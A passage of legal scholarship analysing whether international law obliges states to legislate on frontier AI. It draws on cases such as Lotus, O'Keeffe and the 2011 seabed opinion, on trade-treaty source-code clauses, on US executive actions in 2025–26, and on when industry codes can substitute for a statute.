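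A court that followed *Cannavacciuolo* would have similar kinds of evidence here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an official assessment, like the Italian parliamentary inquiries, and if State A had nominated a member of the advisory panel, it would find the report awkward to disown. The developers who warned the Security Council in September 2026 were insiders describing their own industry. They may have had commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful, so a court should give more weight to their test results than to their predictions.

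A court also judges a government on what it could have known when it failed to act. State A could fairly say that the evidence in the table did not exist yet if the attack on State C's hospitals had taken place in early 2024, but not if it took place in December 2026.

State A could say that it did not know whether AI might cause human extinction, because nobody knew. State C could argue from the European cases, at most, that State A must try to find out. Even that would go beyond those cases, since Italy had to investigate a danger that everyone accepted was real. But it would be a much smaller step than a duty to ban or license frontier models, and it could still lead to legislation. Italy could send inspectors to test the soil, whereas most of the evidence about a frontier model is on its developer's computers. State A would need a legal power to demand that evidence unless the developer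 shared it willingly.

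## When is a state free not to legislate, and when is it barred from doing so?

A government with no power to demand evidence from its developers can answer that this is its own choice. International law rests largely on what states have accepted, and they have never agreed to regulate most subjects. In a democracy, the people who would live under an AI statute elect the legislature that would pass it. They also suffer if it drives away an industry or delays a medicine, while a foreign lawyer who infers a duty to legislate from cases about smelters and rubbish tips does not. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, adds that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power for whoever governs next. On this view, State C must identify a rule that requires a statute on frontier AI before State A has to justify not having one.

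### The Lotus presumption

The usual authority for this view is the *Lotus* case, a 1927 decision of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight Turkish people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France argued that Turkey needed a rule giving it jurisdiction over him, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute him unless a rule forbade it.

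The judges adopted Turkey's approach. They reasoned that the law binding states comes from the states' own free will, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". They found no rule against the prosecution, so Turkey won, though only on the president's casting vote after the judges split six to six. A duty to regulate AI would restrict State A's independence, so on this reasoning State C has to prove that the duty exists.

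State C can also rely on the judgment. The Permanent Court observed that many countries' courts treat an offence as committed on their own territory if its effects occur there. State C could therefore make it a crime to recklessly release a model that kills people in State C, and apply that law to State A's developer. It could not send police to arrest anyone in State A, because the Court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. State C would have to wait for the developer's staff to travel or for State A to extradite them.

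### What Nicaragua added

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that each state may decide certain matters freely, including its political, economic, social and cultural system, and that other states must not coerce it over these choices. The Court found that the United States had broken this rule by arming and training the contra rebels. It also said that no rule limits how many weapons a state may have, except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". A government can argue that if international law requires consent even for limits on armaments, it must also require consent for limits on software.

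*Nicaragua* protects State A less than this suggests. The United States had also cut off aid to Nicaragua and imposed a trade embargo, and the Court did not regard these as a breach of the customary ban on intervention. State C could therefore ban State A's models from its market, unless a trade agreement prohibited this. The Court added that a state free to decide how to hold elections is also free to agree to limits on that freedom, but it found no binding promise by Nicaragua to hold them. State A is likewise free to choose its AI policy until it makes a commitment about it.

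### Does silence mean permission?

Judges have since criticised the *Lotus* presumption. In the 2002 *Arrest Warrant* case, Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal called the *Lotus* judgment "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations". In 2010 the International Court advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law because no rule prohibited it. Judge Bruno Simma objected that this approach reflected "an old, tired view of international law". He thought the law could be neutral about an act, neither forbidding nor permitting it.

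The presumption is also hard to apply when two states' freedoms conflict. State A's independence includes letting its companies release software, but State C's independence surely includes running its hospitals without interference from abroad. A rule that favours independence does not settle which state should give way. States later reversed the result of *Lotus* by treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now allows only the ship's flag state or the accused officer's own country to prosecute after a collision on the high seas.

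These criticisms weaken any claim that international law approves of State A's inaction, but they do not give State C a rule that requires State A to legislate. If the law is neutral on whether states enact AI statutes, State A has broken no obligation by not having one.

State C's stronger argument is that existing law already applies to frontier AI. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court found no comprehensive ban on them, but it still applied the general law of armed conflict, most of which predates those weapons. Likewise, the lack of a treaty on frontier AI does not show that no rule covers it. The no-harm rule and the right to life may cover it even though neither mentions software, and if they do, State A cannot rely on *Lotus* to avoid them.

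### Staying outside a custom

A state can sometimes avoid being bound by a new rule of customary law if it objects consistently while the rule is forming, which makes it a *persistent objector*. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, Britain argued that custom let a state close off a bay with a straight line only if the line was no longer than ten miles. The International Court held that no such general rule existed, and that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it.

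In 2018, the International Law Commission set out the conditions under which a state can exempt itself from a rule of customary international law by objecting to it. The state must object while the rule is still forming, express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. A state that objects only after the rule has formed remains bound. The Commission did not address objections to rules that allow no exceptions, such as the ban on torture.

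For AI, whether an objection exempts a state depends on how a court describes the rule. State A can object now and avoid being bound if a separate custom requiring states to regulate frontier developers is emerging, but it is too late to object if the existing no-harm rule already covers software. The United States could hardly claim to have always opposed the no-harm rule, since it was the complainant in *Trail Smelter*. Its claim to have consistently objected would be stronger for cyberspace, where it has already questioned a general duty of due diligence.

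To be free of the legal duty to legislate, a government would have to tell other states that it rejects the duty, and repeat this whenever the matter arose. Disliking regulation is not enough. A president who promises not to stifle innovation is stating a policy, and may not be taking a position on what international law requires.

### What the freedom does not excuse

Objecting to a custom does not release a state from its treaties. In a 1923 opinion on nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco, the Permanent Court accepted that international law does not, in principle, regulate nationality. But it held that a state's discretion is "restricted by obligations which it may have undertaken towards other States" (quoted in McHugh, 2015, *What was the Influence of Cosmopolitan Law on the Permanent Court of International Justice?*). If State A has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it cannot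 use *Lotus* to justify having no law against making nerve gas.

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not invoke its internal law, including its constitution, to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States has never ratified that convention, but the rule binds it as customary international law.

The United States has already lost a case in which federalism was the obstacle to compliance. In *Avena* (2004), the International Court ordered it to review the convictions of about fifty Mexicans on death row, because the authorities had not told them that they could contact their consulate. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the judgment did not bind Texas courts unless Congress made it domestic law. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. The International Court had ordered the United States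 to prevent his execution while it considered a further request from Mexico. In 2009 it found the United States in breach of that order, even though the federal government had asked Texas to comply.

A government that expects a treaty to conflict with its constitution should address the conflict when it joins. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires parties to have laws prohibiting war propaganda and incitement to hatred. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 does not require legislation restricting speech that its constitution protects. It therefore has no duty to pass those laws, but it made no similar reservation about protecting life.

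### Trade rules that protect source code

Some treaties restrict how a state may regulate AI, most directly through *source-code clauses* in trade agreements. Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer translates into instructions it can run. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) traces the clauses to complaints that countries such as China made foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. The EU, Japan and the United States have nevertheless included them in agreements with partners not accused of this practice.

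The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada) has a broad ban on requiring access to source code. Under Article 19.16, in the text Global Affairs Canada publishes as *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, a party may not make access to a program's source code a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the program if a person or company from another party owns it. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". A regulator may still demand the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure.

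The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower ban with different exceptions. Article 14.17, which Intellectual Property Watch (2015) reproduced from the original draft, covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It lets a government require changes to the code to make the software comply with the law, but has no exception for regulators who want to read the code.

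A clause of this kind affected the EU's AI Act before anyone had brought a case. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, citing Euractiv, reports that EU trade officials asked for narrower source-code provisions in the Act so that it would fit the EU's agreement with Britain.

### A law on access before release

Suppose Canada required every frontier developer to give a public body access to a new model thirty days before releasing it there. An American developer that objected would start with Article 19.16. It is a person of another party, and Canada has made access a condition of distribution. The outcome then depends on what the public body wants to see:

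| What the developer must provide | What testers can do with it | Is it source code? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the finished model through an interface | Ask it for dangerous help and record the answers | Probably not, since they see only what the model produces |
| The model's weights | Study its inner workings, and retrain it to look for hidden abilities | Unsettled |
| The code used to train it | Check how the developer built it | Yes |

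Canada could argue that weights are numbers, not text in a programming language, and so are neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it. The developer would reply that the agreement defines an algorithm as any "defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and that the weights determine those steps. CCIA (2025), a trade association for large technology companies, asked the US government to negotiate a new annex barring its partners from demanding model weights as a condition of marketing an AI application. This request suggests some doubt within the industry that Article 19.16 clearly covers weights.

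Canada would need an exception to demand the training code. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, writing in Policy Options (2026), reads the exception for regulators as applying only after harm has occurred and somebody has complained. The word "specific" in the exception gives his reading some support, because a ban on demanding code as a condition of sale would achieve little if a government could examine every product before sale. But officials often inspect and examine things without suspecting anyone, as restaurant inspectors do. Sanchez-Graells, in *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?*, also thinks a less restrictive reading of such exceptions is possible.

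Canada would have a stronger case if its regulator ordered the examination of a particular model, for example after tests through the interface had produced worrying results. The exception refers to a regulatory body or a court, so it may not cover an examination by a private auditor or an institute without regulatory powers.

If that exception failed, Canada could rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which cover measures necessary to protect human life or health. It would have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as testing through the interface, would not be enough. Canada could draw part of its argument from Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), who explain in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* that auditors can assess a system more thoroughly with greater access, and may need its weights as well as details of its training. Canada could also invoke the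 agreement's security exception, which covers measures that a party "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.

USMCA therefore permits a law on testing before release if the law relies mainly on using the model and demands code only in particular cases. The clause also protects only software owned by a person of *another* party, so it does not stop the United States from demanding an American developer's code. In the three-state example, the clause does not restrict State A from regulating its own developer, but it may restrict State C if State C tries to protect itself by inspecting State A's models.

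These rules may change. The Biden administration withdrew American support for source-code secrecy in trade talks (Tech Policy Press, *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code & Algorithms*). In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote to the Trump administration asking it to remove the secrecy clause from USMCA (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). CCIA wants the opposite, and its proposed annex would also rule out "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers. A developer might invoke that provision against a law like the EU's, which uses a computing-power threshold. The United States declined to renew USMCA in its current form, but ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) recorded no legally effective change to the digital rules as of 18 October.

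### Product rules, speech and investors

Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, mandatory product requirements must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, and governments should base them on international standards where suitable ones exist. Safety and national security are legitimate objectives, so a testing rule that treats foreign and domestic models alike should usually comply. But the agreement applies to goods, and it is unsettled whether a model that customers use over the internet is a good or a service. If it is a service, a country's obligations depend largely on what it has promised for that sector.

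Freedom of expression is a more serious limit on some kinds of law. Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and allows only restrictions that are provided by law and necessary for aims such as national security or public health. Under this test, it is easy to defend a ban on releasing models that guide people through making nerve gas, but not a licensing law that lets officials reject a model because its answers embarrass the government. Researchers who publish a model's weights may also argue that publication is itself expression. American courts would ask a similar question under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

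Investment treaties protect foreign owners against expropriation and unfair treatment, and many let them sue the host state before an arbitration tribunal. They do not generally prevent regulation in the public interest. When Uruguay required larger health warnings on cigarette packets and restricted the sale of brand variants, Philip Morris brought a claim and lost in 2016. A foreign investor in an AI company would have a better case if State A had specifically promised not to regulate the company's models and then broken the promise. Even if the investor won, the tribunal would normally award money and leave the law in place.

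### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, the federal government has used its freedom to try to stop the American states from regulating AI, set up voluntary testing, and remove a model from the market without any new statute.

Attempts to override, or *pre-empt*, state AI laws began in Congress. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which created a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.

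An executive order cannot by itself cancel a valid state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that Congress pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Their draft would also put existing federal programmes into statute (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal pre-emption in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

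International law does not prescribe which level of government regulates. If the United States owes a duty of diligence over its developers, it can cite state statutes, such as those of California and New York, as part of how it meets that duty. If Congress overrides those statutes without replacing them, the United States loses that defence.

The order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. Just Security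 pointed out that the administration would have needed existing statutory authority or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, which it had just released to the public. The models returned on 1 July. Section 3(c) did not prevent this, because it provides only that the section itself creates no licensing power and leaves the government's other powers unchanged. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers export law a strained basis for the withdrawal, partly because the department itself had said that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a "release". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and that nobody could easily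 tell whether safety or dislike of the company had motivated it. The James Madison Institute's fear of a political choke point therefore applies even without a licensing statute.

Critics concluded that the framework was voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that OpenAI also seemed to have limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

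If the United States has no duty to regulate frontier AI, it is free to do all of this. If it does have a duty of diligence, the events of June make its position harder to defend. The government showed that it could stop a release within days, so it cannot claim to lack the means. An unpublished arrangement that tests models for hacking would also be a poor substitute for the legislation, procedures and enforcement that the International Court requires against environmental harm. Other states cannot check whether the arrangement works, and the order does not provide for testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

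### Does it matter if the protection once existed?

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Many countries have never had such a rule, and it would be odd if the United States were in a worse legal position for having tried one.

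International law generally does not treat repealing a law as a separate wrong from never passing it. A state that has no duty to adopt a law may also repeal it, and a state that has the duty is in breach either way. Some treaties do treat a step backwards as a separate wrong. USMCA forbids its parties to weaken their environmental laws to attract trade or investment. The UN committee that oversees economic and social rights, including the right to health, has said since 1990 that deliberate backward steps need full justification. But no treaty in force has such a rule for AI safety, and the United States has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights.

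Repealing a law differs from never having passed one mainly in the evidence it gives a claimant. A government that once required safety reports has shown that it knew of the risk and that the measure was practicable, two of the things a claimant must prove in a case about due diligence or the right to life. The government can still defend the repeal by showing that the reports were useless or that it adopted something better. The date of the repeal can also help a claimant. If State A's developer had to test its models until March and released a dangerous one untested in April, State C could point to the test that the old law would have required. Against a state that never had such a law, State C would have to persuade the court of what a reasonable law would have contained.

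## When may industry rules take the place of a statute?

Governments without an AI statute often point instead to industry rules, meaning the commitments, codes and safety frameworks that companies adopt voluntarily. State A may rely on such rules indefinitely unless it owes a duty to legislate, in which case it has to show that the rules are enough to meet that duty.

No international court has decided when industry rules may take the place of a statute on AI. The closest decisions concern deep-sea mining, an Irish primary school and a British tabloid newspaper. In each, judges had to decide how far a state could rely on a private arrangement to protect people.

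### How much choice the wording leaves

If a treaty requires a state to make some conduct a crime, a company's promise to avoid that conduct does not help, because a company cannot create a crime. Other obligations leave more choice:

| What the state must provide | Examples | Can industry rules be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A law or a criminal offence | Convention against Torture, Article 4; Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | No, though the law may refer to them |
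| "Legislative, administrative or other measures" | Council of Europe AI convention, Article 1(2) | Sometimes, if they suit the danger |
| Reasonable care | The no-harm rule | Only if a careful state would have relied on them |

Some duties fit more than one row. For instance, the duty to prevent environmental harm is a duty of care that includes passing legislation. A lawyer therefore has to check both the wording of an obligation and how courts have interpreted it.

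### The 2011 seabed opinion

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered the matter most directly in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). "The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A private company may explore or mine there only with a state's sponsorship and a contract with the International Seabed Authority.

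In 2008 Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsored a company that wanted to look for metal-rich nodules, but it later began to worry about liability. Nauru argued that a state that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has, while a sponsor that had to pay for damage in international waters might lose more. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority's Council asked for an advisory opinion, though it replaced Nauru's detailed questions with three broader ones. It asked what legal responsibilities and obligations a sponsoring state has, how far the state is liable if its company breaks the rules, and what "necessary and appropriate measures" the state must take.

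The eleven judges held unanimously that a sponsoring state must use due diligence to get the company to comply, and is not liable for every breach the company commits. But an annex to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also specifies the means, which are "laws and regulations" and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. The Chamber treated both as compulsory. Each state may decide what its laws contain, provided it acts reasonably and in good faith. The laws must be in force throughout the company's contract with the Authority, and the state must keep them under review and make the company's obligations enforceable.

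Could a state simply sign a contract with its company instead? The Chamber held that it could not, and gave several reasons:

- The annex requires laws, so a contract alone does not comply with it.
- Nobody except the company could invoke the contract against the state.
- The contract might never become public, so other states could not easily check what the sponsor had done.
- A sponsor acts in the common interest of all states in the seabed, and a private bargain with one company does not serve that interest.

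Legislation also protects the state. A sponsoring state that has adopted suitable laws and administrative measures is not liable for damage its company causes by breaking the rules, but a state that has not may have to pay if its failure contributed to the damage. Nauru, which had asked how to limit its liability, passed a seabed minerals statute in 2015.

The argument from the annex does not apply to AI, because no treaty in force requires "laws and regulations" on frontier developers. The points about secrecy and enforcement still apply. If State A has a private agreement with its developer to test new models, State C cannot read or rely on it, and will find it hard to tell whether State A has been diligent. But a seabed miner cannot start work until a state has vouched for it, and State A has not vouched for its developer in this way. The opinion therefore helps State C attack an agreement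 as inadequate only after State C has established a duty from some other source.

### When a court insists on a crime

The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a state to use criminal law even though the European Convention on Human Rights does not expressly mention it. *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985) concerned a girl with a mental disability who lived in a privately run home. The day after her sixteenth birthday, the director's son-in-law forced her to have sex with him. Dutch law allowed a prosecution only if the victim herself complained. She was not capable of complaining, and her father could not do it for her.

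The family could have sued for damages, but the Court held that this was not enough because only criminal law could effectively deter such a serious wrong. The gap in the Dutch criminal code therefore violated the girl's right to respect for her private life. The government had argued that the facts were exceptional and the gap unforeseeable. The Court rejected that argument because, as it recalled in *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), the Netherlands should have known that abuse was a risk in such homes and should have legislated for it.

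In *Vo v. France* (2004), by contrast, the harm was accidental. A doctor at a hospital in Lyon confused a pregnant woman with another patient with the same surname and injured her so badly that she had to have an abortion. French courts held that the law on unintentional homicide did not apply to a foetus. The woman argued that only a criminal remedy could satisfy the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights held that, even assuming the right applied, an action for damages against the hospital was enough, and she had had four years to bring one.

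In *Vo*, the Court accepted damages in place of a prosecution as the remedy after an accident, but in the same passage it repeated that states must make regulations compelling hospitals, public or private, to protect patients' lives. The judgment therefore does not show that negligence law is sufficient for AI, though a government that dislikes regulation might cite it for that. The Court has also been stricter about criminal penalties for activities that are dangerous by nature, as in *Öneryıldız*.

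Together the cases suggest that State A needs criminal law for people who deliberately use a model to cause grave harm, but may be able to rely on civil liability for a developer's ordinary carelessness. The civil remedy must work in practice. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone placed an advertisement on a dating website in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, exposing him to the risk of sexual abuse. The boy could in theory have claimed damages from the internet provider, but the Court found this inadequate because nobody could identify the person who posted the advertisement. A patient in State C has a similar problem if the only way to identify the model's user is through the developer's logs, and no law requires the developer to keep or disclose them.

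### Leaving protection to a private body

*O'Keeffe* is the strongest authority against a state that leaves safety to private organisations. In 1973 the principal of Dunderrow National School in Ireland sexually assaulted Louise O'Keeffe, a nine-year-old pupil, about twenty times. The state paid for such schools, licensed their teachers and set the curriculum, but religious bodies owned and managed nearly all of them. A parent's 1971 complaint about the principal went to the school's manager, who did not tell any state authority. A government inspector visited six times between 1969 and 1973, but no complaint reached the state until 1995, after the principal had retired. Prosecutors then charged him with 386 counts involving 21 pupils.

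The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Ireland had not known, and had no reason to know, that this man was a danger to this child. Ireland still lost because it knew from decades of prosecutions that adults committed many sexual crimes against children. When it gave up control of the schools, it should have made sure that someone would detect abuse and report it to a body under state control. Instead, its official guidance told parents to complain to the manager, who was usually a priest. The judges said a state cannot "absolve itself" of its duties to children by delegating them, though they did not object to private management itself.

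Under *O'Keeffe*, general knowledge of a risk can be enough to require a protective framework, which helps State C if State A knew about misuse in general but not about the particular attacker. The case also suggests a weakness in any arrangement that sends reports of dangerous behaviour only to the model's developer.

The analogy has limits. The judges relied heavily on the vulnerability of young children and on primary education being compulsory, but nobody has to use a chatbot. They also split eleven to six, according to the Irish Department of Education and Skills' *Press statement from Dept of Education Skills on ECHR judgment*. A case note, *O'Keeffe v Ireland*, calls the judgment an important expansion of states' duties in places they do not run, so applying it to AI developers would extend a precedent that was itself new.

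### A code of practice for newspapers

Britain successfully defended a system that included self-regulation in *Mosley v. the United Kingdom* (2011). The *News of the World* had published details and pictures of the sexual activities of Max Mosley, then president of the world motor sport federation. He won £60,000 in damages in an English court, but by then the story had already spread widely. He argued that Britain should have had a law requiring newspapers to warn the subjects of such stories before publication, so that they could ask a judge to stop it.

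The European Court of Human Rights held that Britain did not need a statute requiring newspapers to notify people before publishing private information about them. The press had an editors' code, overseen by an industry body called the Press Complaints Commission. But the Commission could not award damages, and the Court did not rely on it alone. The Court also relied on people's right to sue, their ability to seek an injunction if they learned of a story in time, and the data protection statute. The industry rules were therefore supplemented by law that bound the newspapers.

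Several features of the case favoured Britain. A parliamentary committee had considered a duty to give notice and rejected it. Mosley could not name another country with such a duty, and the Court gives governments more latitude where European practice varies. The duty might also have obstructed serious political journalism. State A could make a similar argument about publishing model weights, if weights count as speech, but the argument would be harder to make about testing a model for its ability to design a pathogen. State A's latitude is also likely to shrink if more countries make testing compulsory.

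The judges also said that a duty to give notice would be only as strong as the penalty for ignoring it. The newspaper had already risked paying damages, so it could just as easily have risked a modest fine. This reasoning applies more strongly to a company's own code, which may have no penalty.

The *News of the World* closed two months after the *Mosley* judgment, following reports that its journalists had listened to a murdered schoolgirl's voicemail. The Press Complaints Commission had reported in 2009 that it saw no new evidence of wider phone hacking. It later withdrew that report, and it closed in 2014. These events are a reason not to read *Mosley* as a general endorsement of industry supervision, though they don't undermine its ruling on notice.

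### Practices that can change at will

EU law has the most developed rules on what counts as a substitute for legislation. A directive is an EU law that sets a result and leaves each member state to put it into national law. In 1997 Germany told the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, that its authorities were already applying a directive directly while a law was pending. The court ruled against Germany, holding that administrative practices do not implement a directive, because officials can change them at will and do not publicize them properly. Spain had lost on the same ground in a case that Lexploria reproduces, after its insurance regulator drew up a "Protocol" to fill the gap until parliament acted. Italy also lost in *Commission v Italy* (1993), where it said that its officials would act as the directive required because the rules of good management obliged them to.

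A state does not always need a new statute to implement a directive, or one that copies its wording. The European Court of Justice has accepted that a general legal context may suffice if it ensures that the directive applies fully, clearly and precisely. But if the practices of a state's own officials are not enough, those of private companies, which the state controls less, are presumably not enough either.

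The court has been more open to private agreements that have legal force. In a 1985 case about equal pay in Denmark, it held that a state may leave implementation to employers and unions in the first instance. The state must still guarantee equal pay to workers whom no agreement protects, for example because they do not belong to a union. A 2012 EU directive on electrical waste goes further by letting governments implement a few of its provisions, mainly about information, through agreements with industry. These agreements must be enforceable. The government must publish them, monitor the results, and adopt its own measures if companies do not comply.

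These rulings bind only EU members and concern directives rather than treaties in general. They are useful to other states for their reasoning that people cannot rely on a rule if they cannot find it, or if somebody can withdraw it without telling them.

### The smart mix

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, seem at first more favourable to voluntary measures. The commentary on Principle 3, from which the UN human rights office took its phrase "smart mix", advises states to consider combining national and international measures, and mandatory and voluntary ones.

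A government that uses only voluntary measures lacks the mix of voluntary and mandatory measures that the Guiding Principles describe. Under Principle 3, states should enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights, and periodically assess whether those laws are adequate. The Guiding Principles also say that a company's own complaints procedure should not prevent people from going to court. However, the Principles state that they create no new obligations in international law, so State C can use them to support an interpretation of State A's existing duties but cannot accuse State A of breaching them.

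### Six conditions

From these authorities one can derive six conditions for industry rules to take the place of a statute. No court has adopted them as a single test, and some have more support than others:

| Condition | Main support | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text permits it | The seabed opinion | Settled |
| The rules bind the companies | The seabed opinion; the EU directive cases; *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Settled in those fields, inferred for AI |
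| They cover every relevant company | The Danish equal pay case | Settled in EU law, inferred elsewhere |
| A public body supervises them | *O'Keeffe* | Settled for children at school, inferred for AI |
| Victims have a remedy | *O'Keeffe*; *Vo*; *K.U.* | Settled in human rights law, weaker under the no-harm rule |
| Nobody can drop them at will | The seabed opinion; the EU directive cases | Settled in those fields, inferred for AI |

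Industry rules can meet the requirement that the rules *bind*, because a company can accept a rule voluntarily and be bound by it afterwards, as it would be by a contract or an undertaking to a regulator. Whether a rule binds depends on whether somebody other than the company can enforce it once the company finds it inconvenient.

Coverage is especially important for frontier AI. Most people's privacy is better protected if nine newspapers out of ten respect it, but if nine AI developers out of ten refuse to release a model that helps with biological weapons, the people who want that help will go to the tenth. A code that every current developer has signed may also fail when a new company catches up, unless that company has to join.

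A supervising body needs the power to obtain information that a developer would rather withhold. Irish inspectors visited Dunderrow regularly, but their task was to check the quality of the teaching, so their visits did not protect the pupils. A government institute that sees only the tests a developer chooses to share may be in a similar position.

The right to a remedy has a firm basis in human rights treaties. Ireland also violated this right, because O'Keeffe could sue her abuser but had no effective way to hold the state responsible. The no-harm rule is mainly a duty between governments, and it is less clear that it obliges State A to open its courts to patients from State C.

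A developer can usually revise its own policy overnight. A parliament can also repeal a statute, but it has to do so in public, by a known procedure, and the statute applies until then.

State A could object that this list is too demanding. Due diligence requires reasonable care overall, and if an industry code kept dangerous models off the market, it would be odd to find State A in breach because the code lacked, for example, a complaints procedure. The objection has force. If the text of an obligation requires a law, only a law can satisfy it, but under a duty of care the other five conditions are better understood as evidence of reasonable care than as separate requirements. A scheme that fails one of them may still be adequate, but if it fails all five, State A will have little evidence to give a court beyond the companies' good intentions.

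The conditions are easiest to meet if some law backs the industry's rules. State A could pass a short statute, or use its regulators' existing powers, to require every frontier developer to follow a code of practice that a regulator has approved, and let engineers write most of it. The EU's AI Act similarly combines binding duties with a code of practice. Industry rules can thus replace much of the detail in a statute, but they are unlikely to replace its legal force.

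### Who should make the rules?

A scheme could meet all these conditions and still be a poor way to make rules. It could satisfy State A's legal obligations but lack legitimacy, meaning that the people who live with the rules don't have good reason to accept the authority of those who made them.

The case for industry rules is that developers know the most about their own models and can act faster than legislatures. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules on general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, but they did not begin to apply until August 2025, after developers had released several generations of such models. A company can change its testing procedure in a week. But it can relax the procedure as easily as tighten it, so speed is an advantage only if someone outside the company has a say in how the rules change.

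In *The Governance Triangle* (2009), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compared schemes in which states, companies and campaign groups set standards for business, alone or together. They argued that a good scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to carry out its rules. Companies usually have the expertise and capacity, but they lack independence when they regulate themselves, and they do not represent the people their products might harm. Campaign groups tend to have the opposite strengths. Since no one type of participant has all four qualities, Abbott and Snidal expected mixed schemes to do better. They also stressed that even private schemes operate under the threat that the state may legislate if they fail.

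Expertise is also less relevant here than developers sometimes suggest. An engineer can estimate how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, but engineering cannot determine how much extra danger the public should accept in return for a better model. The developer is badly placed to decide that, because it receives the profit while others bear most of the risk.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to divide these tasks. Elected officials would decide what outcomes they wanted and how much risk is acceptable, and specialists at private regulators would decide how to meet those requirements. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would license the regulators and check their results, and it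 could withdraw a licence.

This would need a statute to oblige each company to choose a regulator, so it is not self-regulation. It should work best where results are easy to measure. For self-driving cars, the government could set a maximum accident rate and compare the regulators after a year. Catastrophes from frontier AI are expected to be very rare, so a lax regulator and a strict one might both report none for a decade, and developers would have a strong incentive to choose the lax one. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, which requires the same expertise it was relying on them to provide.

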